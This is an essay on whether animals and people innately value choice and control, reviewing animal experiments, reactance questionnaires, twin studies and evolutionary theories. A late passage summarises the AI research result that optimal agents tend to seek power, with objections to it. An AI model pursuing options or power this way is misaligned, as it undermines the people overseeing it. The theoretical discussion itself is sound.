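Adolescents learn from the people around them which freedoms to expect, but nobody teaches animals that they have a right to choose. If animals like choosing or being in control, a learned sense of entitlement can't be the reason. But they could have learned to like it from its consequences, so experimenters have to check whether choosing has brought an animal more food, more variety or useful information.

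### Rats and pigeons with a choice of routes

In 1970 Voss and Homzie gave rats two paths through a maze to the same food. One was direct, and the other let the rat choose between routes. The rats took the path with a choice more often, and Voss and Homzie concluded that choice is valuable in itself. Munuera and colleagues, who used a version of this task with humans, consider that conclusion open to debate. The rats may have preferred the path with a choice only because it gave them more to explore.

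A pigeon in a box with a few lit keys has less to explore. In the experiments in *Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975), pigeons pecked one of two keys to reach a second stage, where they either had a choice of keys or had to peck a particular one for food. They preferred the stage with a choice, but they also preferred informative lights to uninformative ones. In later experiments, pigeons chose an option that gave food 20% of the time over one that gave it 50% of the time when only the first came with a signal that food was coming. These birds gave up 60% of their food for information they couldn't use, so even a small difference in information might make a free choice attractive.

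In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) let pigeons choose between a free stage and a forced stage, each with four keys. The free stage had three green keys, which could produce food, and one red key, which couldn't. The forced stage had one green key and three red ones. In both stages, one key differed in colour from the other three, so the stages carried the same amount of information. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free stage. But that stage also showed them three signals of food instead of one, which may have attracted them even if they didn't care about choosing. Catania and Sagvolden left open whether the preference is learned or innate. Pigeons may learn that a choice is more likely to include whatever they want at the moment, or evolution may have favoured birds that prefer to have a choice.

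Later experiments suggest that the preference for free choice is weak. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, found that pigeons usually preferred one standard key to two small ones, so a slightly awkward key was enough to outweigh the attraction of choosing. Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, found that pigeons recently given only free choice quickly came to prefer forced choice, and vice versa, as one would expect if they liked novelty. Researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) also found that pigeons kept varying their pecks even when food was certain.

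An even simpler explanation for pigeons' apparent preference for choice is that they like particular places. A bird that prefers the left-hand key can always peck it when it has a choice, but only some of the time when the experimenter decides. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference for spatial location* (2026) reports a test of this idea with eleven pigeons, in which every option gave food half the time. Three birds preferred having a choice, seven were roughly indifferent and one preferred having none. Two of the three that preferred a choice also strongly favoured one location, which leaves one bird whose preference for choice had no other obvious explanation.

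Pigeons sometimes avoid choices. In *Escape from Freedom* (1981), Hayes, Kapust and colleagues offered them a small portion of food soon or a larger one later. When the small portion was a poor alternative, the birds preferred a path that led only to the larger one over a path that offered both. In 1999, Suzuki found that long-tailed macaques did not prefer a path that led only to the best option over one that offered a choice. They took the path with a choice more often when it contained more of the options they liked, so they apparently cared about what they could choose and not just about choosing.

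### Monkeys that set the order of their tasks

In 2014 Bonnie Perdue and colleagues tested whether monkeys prefer to choose the order of their tasks when the choice changes almost nothing else. Six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys earned food pellets by doing four computer tasks, such as chasing a moving target with a cursor. They had to do all four, but before each round they picked one of two icons. One icon let them choose the order of the tasks, and the other let the computer choose it. In one version of the experiment, the computer used a random order. In the other, it copied the order the monkey had most recently chosen, so the monkey got an order it liked either way.

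At first the monkeys had no clear preference in either version, perhaps because they hadn't learned what the icons did. The experimenters then gave them much longer tests, with about 480 choices for each new pair of icons. The percentages below show how often the monkeys picked the free icon, averaged over the animals.

| Pair of icons | Rhesus, random order | Capuchins, random order | Rhesus, copied order | Capuchins, copied order |
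|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| Second | 61% | 64% | 52% | 53% |
| Third | 80% | 80% | 58% | 48% |

By the third pair, all eleven monkeys preferred choosing the order to getting a random one. But monkeys that could choose did their favourite tasks first, and these were probably quicker, so the pellets may have come sooner. *Get It While It's Hot* describes four rhesus monkeys that could take four foods in any order, and all of them also began with their two favourites.

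When the computer copied the monkeys' own order, most of the preference disappeared. With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred to choose, but none of the five capuchins that took part did. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports that the monkeys kept their preference in this condition, but only some did.

Perdue and colleagues also write that no monkey preferred the copied order, but their statistical test could detect only a preference for choosing. With the first pair, a capuchin called Logan picked the free icon just 112 times in 480. A monkey that picked at random would average 240, with a standard deviation of

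√(480 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11,

so Logan was almost 12 standard deviations below chance. He may not have disliked choosing, since monkeys can get into the habit of picking one icon or like the look of it. But the same could be true of monkeys that picked the free icon.

The experiment with rhesus monkeys is better evidence that choice can be rewarding in itself. The monkeys' preference for choosing the order rose from 50% to 58% over more than 1,400 choices, even though choosing brought them no extra food. Hull predicted that a learned reward would fade once it stopped leading to anything else. However, the preference was small, the experiment used only five males, and they had just spent months, or at least many hundreds of rounds, on a version in which choosing had a practical advantage.

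Animals also work better when they have some choice. In *Perceived Control in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Washburn, Hopkins and Rumbaugh (1991) found that monkeys did better on tasks they had selected than on tasks the experimenters had assigned. The monkeys may simply have picked whatever they felt like doing at that moment. Michael Beran and colleagues (2007) found that capuchins did better on some parts of some tasks when they chose the order of the tasks, even compared with when they were given an order they had chosen earlier. This is harder to explain by what the monkeys felt like doing, though a monkey may not want the same order twice.

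### Mice that undo the experimenter's changes

In the 1960s J. Lee Kavanau gave white-footed mice levers that controlled the lights and a motor-driven running wheel. The mice often started the wheel and ran in it, but when Kavanau started it, they tended to stop it. They also reversed his changes to the lights. If the mice had wanted only to run, they should have left the wheel on when Kavanau started it.

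Kavanau's white-footed mice liked running. In *Behavior of captive white-footed mice*, Kavanau (1967) reports that wild mice ran as far as 31 kilometres in 24 hours in his wheels. In *Wheel running in the wild*, Meijer and Robbers (2014) found that free-living mice also used wheels placed outdoors, so wheel running is not just a symptom of captivity.

A mouse stopping a wheel that an experimenter has started looks more like defiance than any other animal evidence, but the mouse may stop it because the sudden movement is frightening or comes at a bad time. When the mouse starts the wheel itself by pressing a lever, it expects the movement and wants to run. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to give a warning and start the wheel just when the mouse was about to start it. Even if the mouse still stopped the wheel, it might want to cause the movement itself without having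 any idea that a person had interfered.

### Raising animals with and without control

Researchers often use a *yoked* design to separate the effects of control from the effects of the rewards it brings. One animal, the master, has a lever that delivers food. Its yoked partner's lever does nothing, but the partner gets food whenever the master does. Both animals receive the same amount at the same times, so a later difference between them can't be due to one having had more food. Researchers used similar pairings with electric shocks to study learned helplessness.

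In the yoked design, the two animals differ in more than control. The master knows when food is coming, gets more exercise and can wait until it is hungry, while food may arrive when its partner wants to sleep. The same pellet may therefore be worth less to the yoked animal. Masters may also benefit from learning that effort brings rewards, which doesn't require a separate wish for control.

In 1973 Justin Joffe, Richard Rawson and James Mulick raised rats in cages where pressing levers produced food and water and changed the lighting. Yoked rats got the same food, water and lighting changes regardless of what they did. When the experimenters later put both groups in an unfamiliar open space, the rats raised with control explored more and defecated less, which researchers take as a sign of less fear.

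In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) studied 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. From their second month, monkeys in two "master" groups could work levers for food, water and treats, while two "yoked" groups received whatever the masters earned. The fifth group lived in an ordinary laboratory cage. Months later, the masters were less afraid of a mechanical robot than the yoked monkeys and explored a playroom more. They also coped better with separation from their companions, but only when they could do something about it.

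On most measures, the yoked monkeys did no worse than those from the ordinary cage. Mineka and colleagues conclude that control helped the masters and that lack of control did not harm the yoked monkeys. But the yoked monkeys had more varied treats than those in the ordinary cage, which could have hidden some harm. Monkeys in the same group also influence one another, so one unusually bold or fearful infant might have changed the results for a whole group. This is a serious possibility because there were only two groups of each kind.

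The effects don't appear on every measure. Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, gave 12 infant monkeys treats for 12 weeks, some for pressing a lever and others regardless of what they did. The monkeys whose levers worked pressed them more, but the two groups had similar resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

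These experiments show that control can be good for young animals, but they don't show whether animals want it. Researchers could test this by letting the yoked monkeys move to a cage with a working lever and the same supply of food. If monkeys that had never had control moved there and stayed, a habit of controlling things couldn't explain their choice, although a liking for novelty still might.

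### Choice and control in zoos

Older animals can benefit from control too. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an experiment in which monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about as little cortisol as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys that could not control the noise had more. Marmosets did better with extra light or heat, and better still when they could turn it on and off themselves.

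Zookeepers can also give animals access to places without making them go there. When polar bears could enter private dens, they paced less, repeated other pointless movements less often, and played together more, though they used the dens only slightly more. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed signs of better moods when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas.

*Choice, control, and animal welfare* suggests that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens themselves. But an open door can be useful even to an animal that rarely goes through it. A bear may be calmer if it knows it can get away from visitors or another bear, much as Glass and Singer's volunteers were less affected by noise they could have stopped.

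How much an animal uses something is also a poor guide to how much it wants it. American mink with both a nest box and a swimming bath spent far more time in the box, yet worked much harder to reach the bath. Their cortisol rose when they lost access to the bath, but not when they lost access to the box. If mink minded losing any option, losing the box should have raised their cortisol too, so apparently they minded losing the bath because they wanted to swim.

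### Working for food that is also free

Animals sometimes work for food while identical food lies in a dish beside them, which psychologists call *contrafreeloading*. A liking for control would explain this, since the animal makes its own food appear. *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food* (Carder and Berkowitz, 1970) found that rats preferred to earn their food if the work wasn't too hard. But *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food* (Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher, 1973) found that most rats preferred the free food, and pigeons in a 2018 experiment preferred food that was easier to reach. If these animals have a drive for control, a little extra effort often overcomes it.

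A common explanation is that animals work to learn about a food source. A rat that keeps checking whether the lever works can use it if the dish runs out. Animals may also enjoy food more after some effort. *Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort* (2004) attributes the pigeons' shift to contrast, because food is a bigger improvement after hard work than after easy work.

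Neither explanation fits the behavior of Japanese macaques especially well. They kept responding to make films play even while other films played automatically, though the films didn't feed them or give them anything to work for later. The monkeys may have liked controlling the screen or been curious about what their responses did. As captive animals, they may also have been bored. O'Connor and Reinhardt recommend letting caged monkeys work for food in *Caged Stumptailed Macaques Voluntarily Work for Ordinary Food*, partly because laboratory cages give them so little to do.

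### Whether animals show reactance

An animal would show reactance if it wanted something more strongly because another animal or a person had forbidden it. A good test would compare this response with the animal's response to the same loss when nobody had caused it. Such experiments are hard to find, and *Choice, control, and animal welfare* lists the effects of taking away an established choice among the questions researchers still need to study.

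Perdue and Brown came close to finding reactance in capuchins, which could choose between two icons. Both icons gave the same amount of food on average, but one was riskier. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey picked it again. The capuchins sometimes chose the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen. Like the students who lost their third-favourite record, they acted as if an option they hardly needed was worth having. But nobody had forbidden that option, and the monkeys may just have wanted variety.

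An animal that tries harder to get something back isn't necessarily showing reactance. In 1952 Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel found that rats that had learned to expect food at the end of one alley ran faster down a second alley when the food was missing. The rats could respond this way without knowing that anyone had removed the food.

Chimpanzees seem to notice who is responsible for a loss. Josep Call and colleagues found in 2004 that chimpanzees left sooner when a person deliberately withheld food than when he tried to hand it over and failed. In a 2007 experiment by Keith Jensen and colleagues, chimpanzees could pull a rope to collapse a table and stop another chimpanzee from eating. They did this more often when the other chimpanzee had stolen their food than when the experimenter had taken it and given it away. This looks more like revenge on a thief than a general objection to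 interference, because the experimenter had interfered too. Neither experiment measured whether the chimpanzees wanted the food more because it had been withheld or taken.

To test for reactance in chimpanzees, a keeper could give them two equally good foods for several weeks and then deliberately lock one away while some of them watched. Other chimpanzees would lose the same food because a hatch jammed. If those that saw the keeper lock it away later worked harder to get it than the others did, they would be showing something close to reactance without any human idea of rights.

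## Twin studies and personality scales

People often reacted in opposite ways to the same experiment on choice. When they could pay to pick between two equally good lotteries, just over half did, and about a quarter paid to have a stranger pick. Psychologists measure such differences with questionnaires, and by giving them to twins they can estimate how much of the variation is due to genes.

### Questionnaires about reactance and control

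Merz published the first questionnaire on trait reactance in German in 1983. Its 18 items, such as "I react strongly to duties and regulations", worked less well in English translation. In 1991 Dowd and colleagues, who studied psychotherapy, wrote 112 items based on Brehm's description of reactance and kept 28 of them, including "I am relatively opinionated", as the *Therapeutic Reactance Scale*.

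Many researchers now use the *Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*, which Hong and Page published in 1989 with 14 items and Hong later cut to 11. People rate how far they agree with each item from 1 to 5. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, list the items under four headings:

| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional response to restricted choice | "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." |
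| Reactance to advice | "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion." |
| Reactance to compliance | "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." |
| Resisting influence from others | "When someone forces me to do something, I feel like doing the opposite." |

Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper's Desirability of Control Scale (1979) measures how much people want control, whether or not anyone is threatening it. Its 20 items include "I enjoy making my own decisions". Scores correlated only weakly with people's beliefs about how much control they have, so wanting control and believing one has it seem to be largely separate traits.

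### Doubts about the scales

Hong thought the items formed four groups, but later researchers proposed many other groupings. Waris and colleagues (2020), in *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale*, tested 12 of these groupings on 624 Finnish parents, and none fitted well. Their analysis pointed to a single trait behind the answers, both in these parents and in 518 people recruited through Facebook, but this trait accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the answers.

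Small changes in wording also matter. In the first Finnish translation, "I resist the attempts of others to influence me" became something closer to "I am able to resist" them, and people's answers to this item were then only weakly related to their other answers. An easygoing person may be able to resist influence but rarely want to.

If the scales measure the same trait, people who score high on one should also score high on the others. An English version of Merz's questionnaire correlates with the Therapeutic Reactance Scale at only .50 to .58, so scores on one account for a quarter to a third of the variation in scores on the other.

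Several of Hong's items are about anger. Someone may agree with "It irritates me when someone points out things which are obvious to me" because she is irritable in general. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, Hong scores correlate with measures of anger and depression. Waris and colleagues also found that high scorers tended to be less agreeable and less conscientious. They admit that they may have exaggerated the link with agreeableness, because one of their two agreeableness questions was about being critical and quarrelsome, which is close to Hong's item "I find contradicting others stimulating".

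In 2006 Anca Miron and Brehm himself objected to treating reactance as a trait, since in Brehm's theory its strength depends on the particular freedom and threat. A girl might fight to keep a friend but let her parents choose her school, while her brother does the opposite. If most people are like this, a person's average score poorly predicts how she will react to a particular order. Miron and Brehm also complained that the scales explain little and may measure only emotion. People give fairly similar answers when they retake the Hong scale six weeks later, but they would also do so if it measured a lasting tendency to get annoyed.

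A better test is whether high scorers react more strongly when somebody threatens their freedom. Paul Silvia pointed out in 2006 that Hong scores did not consistently predict reactions to threatening messages. *Don’t Tread on Me* describes a more favourable result by Soveri and colleagues, who told some people that COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory and others that it was voluntary. The mandatory version produced more reactance, but only among people with higher trait reactance. Waris and colleagues suggest rebuilding the scale from items that pass tests of this kind. For example, the items should predict how smokers respond to an employer's ban on smoking during working hours better than agreeableness alone does.

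### Therapy and vaccination

The largest reported effects come from psychotherapy. A directive therapist sets the pace, gives instructions and assigns homework, while a nondirective one lets the patient lead. Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011), in *Resistance/Reactance Level*, pooled 12 studies with 1,102 patients to test whether resistant patients do better with nondirective therapy and cooperative patients with directive therapy. Well-matched patients did much better than badly matched ones (d = 0.82). If outcomes follow bell curves, a randomly chosen well-matched patient would do better than a randomly chosen badly matched one about 72% of the time. A 2018 update with 13 studies, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, found almost the same effect (d = 0.79).

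These figures are less certain than they look. Effects in the individual studies ranged from 0.14 to 1.40, yet Beutler and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of just 0.81 to 0.86 for the average. With 1,102 patients in two equal groups, the interval would be about 0.70 to 0.94 even if every study had measured the same effect. Beutler also co-authored five of the twelve studies.

The studies are weak evidence about trait reactance in particular, because most of them did not use a reactance scale. Some measured anger, some used a general clinical personality test, and two counted patients with borderline personality disorder as resistant. An angry or distrustful patient might do badly with a directive therapist without caring much about freedom.

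In *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) surveyed people in 24 countries and found that those with higher trait reactance tended to be more opposed to vaccination. This fits the idea that some people reject vaccines partly because authorities recommend them. But people who distrust vaccines for other reasons may also face more pressure from doctors and relatives, and so become more sensitive to pressure.

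### How twin studies estimate heritability

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that A is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences, and C is the share due to things that both twins experience, such as their parents' rules. If genetic effects simply add up,

identical-twin correlation = A + C

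fraternal-twin correlation = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, which gives the formula that the geneticist Douglas Falconer published in 1960:

heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* provides an example. One of the traits in this study was *self-directedness*, which covers self-determination, a sense of responsibility and control over one's own behaviour. Scores correlated at .52 in 423 pairs of identical twins and at .36 in 408 pairs of fraternal twins, so

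heritability = 2 × (.52 − .36) = .32

shared environment = .52 − .32 = .20

The remaining .48 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. The study's own statistical model gave similar figures of .29, .22 and .49.

Twin studies assume that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Critics doubt this, and Burt and Simons (2014) called on criminologists to give up heritability studies. Barnes (2014) defended the studies.

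### Twin studies of related traits

Nobody seems to have published a twin study of trait reactance or of Burger and Cooper's desire for control. Studies of related traits are only indirect evidence.

Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness*, studied *locus of control*, the belief that outcomes depend on one's own behaviour rather than on outside forces. Thousands of Swedish twins aged 51 to 66 chose between pairs of statements, such as whether people's unhappiness is partly due to bad luck or results from their own mistakes. Twins' scores correlated at about .30 for identical pairs and .10 for fraternal pairs.

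Falconer's formula would give a heritability of .40 here, which is impossible because genes can't account for more of the variation than identical twins share. The formula can overestimate heritability when the effects of genes depend on their combination. Fraternal twins rarely inherit the same combinations, so they are less than half as similar as identical twins. Mosing and colleagues allowed for this and estimated a heritability of .30. But they measured how much control people think they have, and someone who believes that luck decides most things can still want more control.

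A 1992 study of work values by Lauren Keller and colleagues came closer to measuring the need for autonomy. It compared 43 pairs of twins who had grown up apart. One of the values it measured was autonomy, meaning the chance to try out one's own ideas and make one's own decisions. On average, genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in the values, but with so few twins, the estimate for any single value is very uncertain.

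Other studies concern breaking or following rules. According to Barnes, genes account for roughly half of the variation in antisocial behaviour. But people can break rules for money or excitement, so antisocial behaviour isn't a measure of reactance either. 1cademy's *Heritable Personality Traits Identified in Twin Studies* lists obedience to authority among the traits with a heritability above .50 in a Minnesota study of twins who grew up apart. The questionnaire in that study measured approval of tradition and strict discipline, and a person can approve of discipline in general and still resent being disciplined.

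A twin study of trait reactance would probably find that it is moderately heritable too, because psychological traits nearly always are. *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* cites an analysis of almost 3,000 twin studies in which the average heritability of psychological traits was about 50%.

### What a twin study of reactance could show

Even a high heritability would not show that reactance is innate, just as it would not show that wearing earrings is innate. A child whose genes make her irritable may quarrel more with her parents, be given more orders and learn to resent being told what to do. Trait reactance could then be partly heritable even if children learned everything they believe about freedom.

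Zero heritability wouldn't show that people learn reactance, either. If everyone were born with the same tendency, scores might correlate at .30 in both identical and fraternal twin pairs because of shared experiences, and Falconer's formula would give 2 × (.30 − .30) = 0.

Twin studies can miss learning in the same way. If every Swedish child learned that parents shouldn't choose their children's friends, this belief would not make twins more similar to each other than to strangers, so the estimated effect of shared environment would be zero even though everyone had learned the belief from their culture. Twin studies within one country therefore can't rule out learned entitlement.

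Twin studies could help answer the narrower question of whether trait reactance is anything more than irritability. Researchers would measure both traits in the same twins and check whether the same genetic differences account for both. Mosing and colleagues did this with locus of control and found that most of its heritability was separate from that of *behavioural inhibition*, a tendency to be fearful in new situations. If much of the heritability of reactance remained after removing what it shared with anger and low agreeableness, that would suggest genes influence something more specific to freedom. That influence could still be indirect, for instance if genes affect how quickly a person learns that other people's orders are bad for her.

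### How much people differ

Hachaturyan and colleagues gave the 11 Hong items to 4,013 adults in the United Kingdom. The average score was about 2.98 on the scale from 1 to 5, close to "neither agree nor disagree", with a standard deviation of about 0.52. Some of this spread is due to error. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* cites a reliability of about .80 for the whole scale, so the standard deviation of people's true scores would be

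0.52 × √.80 ≈ 0.47.

If these scores follow a bell curve, the least reactant tenth of people score below about 2.4 and the most reactant tenth score above about 3.6. Someone near the lower boundary might disagree with seven of the statements and be undecided about four, while someone near the upper boundary might agree with seven and be undecided about the rest.

The real range may be wider, because people who hate being told what to do are probably less willing to fill in questionnaires. Waris and colleagues found that the people they recruited through Facebook scored substantially higher than the Finnish parents, who belonged to a long-running family study. They suggest that more compliant people may be more likely to stay in such a study, though parents of small children may also be reluctant to admit being defiant.

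The scale has no true zero, so a score of 2 doesn't mean a person has half as much reactance as someone who scores 4, and a score of 1 doesn't mean she has none. But the people at both ends were ordinary adults who had signed up for a ten-minute survey. Normal people therefore seem to differ a lot in how strongly they react to lost freedoms, and a person can evidently live an ordinary life with a much weaker reaction than most. It is unclear how much of this difference was present at birth.

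## Evolutionary and computational explanations

Biologists and computer scientists have asked what an animal or a machine would gain from liking choice or resisting control. Their arguments are weaker evidence than experiments. Natural selection could have produced a drive for autonomy if it would have helped human ancestors, but useful traits do not always evolve. People would benefit from a third set of teeth, for example, but have not evolved one. A useful behaviour may also be learned rather than innate. Theory is more helpful for working out what to look for, because different things should trigger a drive that evolved to keep useful options open and one that evolved to stop other people taking advantage.

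### Keeping options open

Robert White thought that effectance, his proposed motive to affect one's surroundings, is useful because it operates when nothing else is urgent. A well-fed young animal that plays with sticks learns what it can do with them, and may need that knowledge later when it is hungry.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) similarly argue in *Empowerment* that a liking for options could guide behaviour as pain does. An animal that burns itself feels pain and moves away without working out how the injury will affect its survival. Pain is a rough guide to what harms it. People would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and Salge and colleagues suggest that they value being prepared.

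Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure this in 2005. An agent's *empowerment* is the maximum information that its actions can carry about what its sensors later detect:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state of the sensors, and I is how much one can learn about either by observing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. A girl who can spend Saturday in any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If her parents restrict her to two places, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

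Empowerment reproduces Brehm's prediction that losing an option matters more when there are fewer to begin with. Losing one of two options reduces empowerment by one bit, while losing one of twenty reduces it by log₂ 20 − log₂ 19 ≈ 0.07 bits. Because the measure ignores how good the options are, it could also explain why students minded losing their third-favourite record. But it also implies that an animal that cared only about empowerment should mind losing any option, whereas mink seemed to mind losing their swimming bath but not their nest box.

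It also fits badly with the experiment in which a computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had selected. Without swaps, the free option gave people 1 bit of empowerment. When the computer swapped 30% of the pictures, it gave them only

1 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12 bits.

People who wanted empowerment should have lost most of their interest in the free option, but they went on taking it nearly as often.

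Salge and colleagues accept that the evidence so far is not conclusive, but they suggest that animals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. They don't claim that animals calculate it. Even this as-if claim is hard to test, because a dead animal has no empowerment, so an animal that cared only about finding food would usually protect its empowerment too.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025) describes studies from the 1970s that seem to show babies enjoying control for its own sake. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied ribbons from babies' feet to mobiles, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobiles move. In such experiments, babies kept acting even when they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when they caused the movement, but not when the mobile moved regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier wrote that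 control seemed "to have become the reward". Her wording leaves open whether babies are born liking control or come to like it after it has brought them something interesting.

In their own experiment, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of stars. The first machine made every star the same size, whichever slot it went into. The second made a star large, medium or small depending on the slot, and the third made stars of random sizes. Only the second machine offered any empowerment, because the choice of slot did not affect the size on the other two. The experimenters then asked participants which machine they would keep. If participants had chosen at random, a third would have kept the second machine.

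| Purpose | Children who kept the controllable machine | Adults who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Work (making new things) | 49% | 75% |
| Play | 31% | 59% |

Someone who has to make particular things needs a machine she can control, so the answers about work fit a derived preference for control. Play is a better test of whether people like control for its own sake, and the children showed no preference in that case. Some may not have understood the machines, since only 46% picked the right slot when the experimenters asked for an extra-small star. Still, if children were born with a strong liking for control, it would probably show when they play.

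A mathematical result from AI research shows how an agent can prefer having options without valuing them for their own sake. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The left door leads to one place, where the agent has to stay. The right door leads to two places, and the agent can stay in whichever it likes better. The three places are worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the agent, in an unknown order. There are six ways to assign the points, and in four of them the best place is behind the right door. If the right door led to eight places, it would be the better choice in eight-ninths of the possible assignments.

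*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this. The theorem applies when the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, so that the smaller set would fit inside the larger if the places were relabelled. The agent must also have no other way to reach those places. Then, whatever the places are worth, at least as many rearrangements of those values favour the action with more options as favour the other. The paper defines *power* as how well an agent could do on average over a range of goals. A room with two places gives more power than a dead end, for the same reason that the girl with two possible plans for Saturday did better on average when she could choose. The theorem in effect describes how derived preferences arise in general.

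The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent always acts optimally, and that every rearrangement of the values counts equally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour, which may be far from optimal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that we can't learn much about a particular agent by counting rearrangements of its values, because it acts on the values it has. Suppose one door leads to a thousand rooms where an agent can do nothing but count sheep, and another leads to a few interesting rooms. The theorem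 implies that an agent would choose the first door under most goals. If we reply that a sensible agent would treat the thousand rooms as one, we are no longer just counting options.

Thorstad's objections to predictions about AI also matter for humans. Evolution did not assign people's goals at random. Nearly everyone wants food, warmth and company, so selection could have favoured a liking for the particular things that provide them. A general liking for options would help most where people couldn't foresee what they would want or where they would find it.

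### Resisting other people

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks resisting domination is useful in itself. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that hunter-gatherers live as equals because the rest of the group acts together against anyone who tries to dominate it. Group members ridicule a man who gives orders, ignore him or move away, and occasionally kill him. Low-ranking chimpanzees also sometimes join forces against a dominant male. Boehm concludes that humans have inherited tendencies to dominate, to submit, and to resent being dominated.

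Because his theory includes all three tendencies, it can explain both rebellion and obedience, which makes it hard to refute. Taiwanese students showed reactance when outsiders threatened their freedom but not when their own group did, although the theory might lead one to expect people to be especially sensitive to a would-be ruler in their own group. Groups that kill bullies can also kill people who break the group's rules. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such killings made humans less aggressive and more inclined to conform. The same alliances could therefore have favoured people who resented one man's orders but obeyed the group's.

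Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that even loving parents and their children have partly different genetic interests. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours mothers who want a daughter to help her brother whenever he gains more than the daughter loses. But the daughter is only half as closely related to a full brother as she is to herself. Suppose looking after him lowers her reproductive success by 3 units and raises his by 4. Her mother benefits from making her do it, because 4 > 3, but the daughter does not, because 4/2 < 3. Trivers therefore expected children to have evolved some resistance to being shaped by their parents.

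This theory predicts that people resist particular demands more than control in general. For example, it predicts that a girl would object to an order to babysit but happily obey an order to eat the last piece of cake. The theory fits three-year-old Saarak, who screamed when the new baby got her mother's milk, better than it fits a teenager who wants to choose her own music.

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed in 2009 that anger evolved for bargaining. A man who wakes all his neighbours to save himself a minute evidently gives their welfare little weight. By getting angry, they threaten to harm him or stop cooperating with him unless he gives it more. If this is right, people who can do more harm, or whose cooperation is worth more, should get angry more easily. Sell and colleagues found that stronger men reported getting angry more easily, as did women who considered themselves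 attractive. But strong men may simply have learned that anger works for them.

If reactance is anger of this kind, people should care what a restriction implies about them. This would explain why players in Falk and Kosfeld's game minded a minimum less when the experimenters imposed it than when the other player did, but not why students were about as angry at the landlord who apologised as at the one who hung up.

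Resisting a demand can also be worthwhile even when giving in once would do less harm. Suppose an employee loses 5 units of well-being by working one Saturday and 8 by arguing with her manager. If he will ask only once, she should give in. If he will ask five times unless she refuses the first time, she loses 25 units by giving in each time, so arguing is better. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions help in such cases, because a manager can expect an employee who calculates her losses to back down but can't be as sure that an angry one will.

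People might therefore resent losing options they hardly want because they wish to be known as hard to push around. If so, they should resent it more when other people are watching, or when the same person is likely to make further demands. But the employee could learn from experience that giving in invites more demands, so she needn't have an innate motive to protect her reputation.

### The storm and the tyrant

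If reactance evolved to protect options, people who lose their only road to a beach should feel it equally whether a storm closed the road or a mayor did so on a whim, because they lose the same option. If it evolved for bargaining with other people, only the mayor's closure should provoke it, because anger can't influence a storm.

Brehm's theory counts impersonal obstacles, such as storms, as threats to freedom. Some of the experiments, such as those with the missing record and the toddlers' barrier, also involved the loss of an option without an order. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* describes similar experiments with 96 German pupils aged 15 to 17, who learned that two of the four records they could choose from were unavailable. This changed how attractive they found the records, though nobody had given them an order. If they got their full choice back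 at once, the change disappeared, but if they got it back later, a weaker change remained. Neither theory explains very well why some pupils were still reacting after they got the options back.

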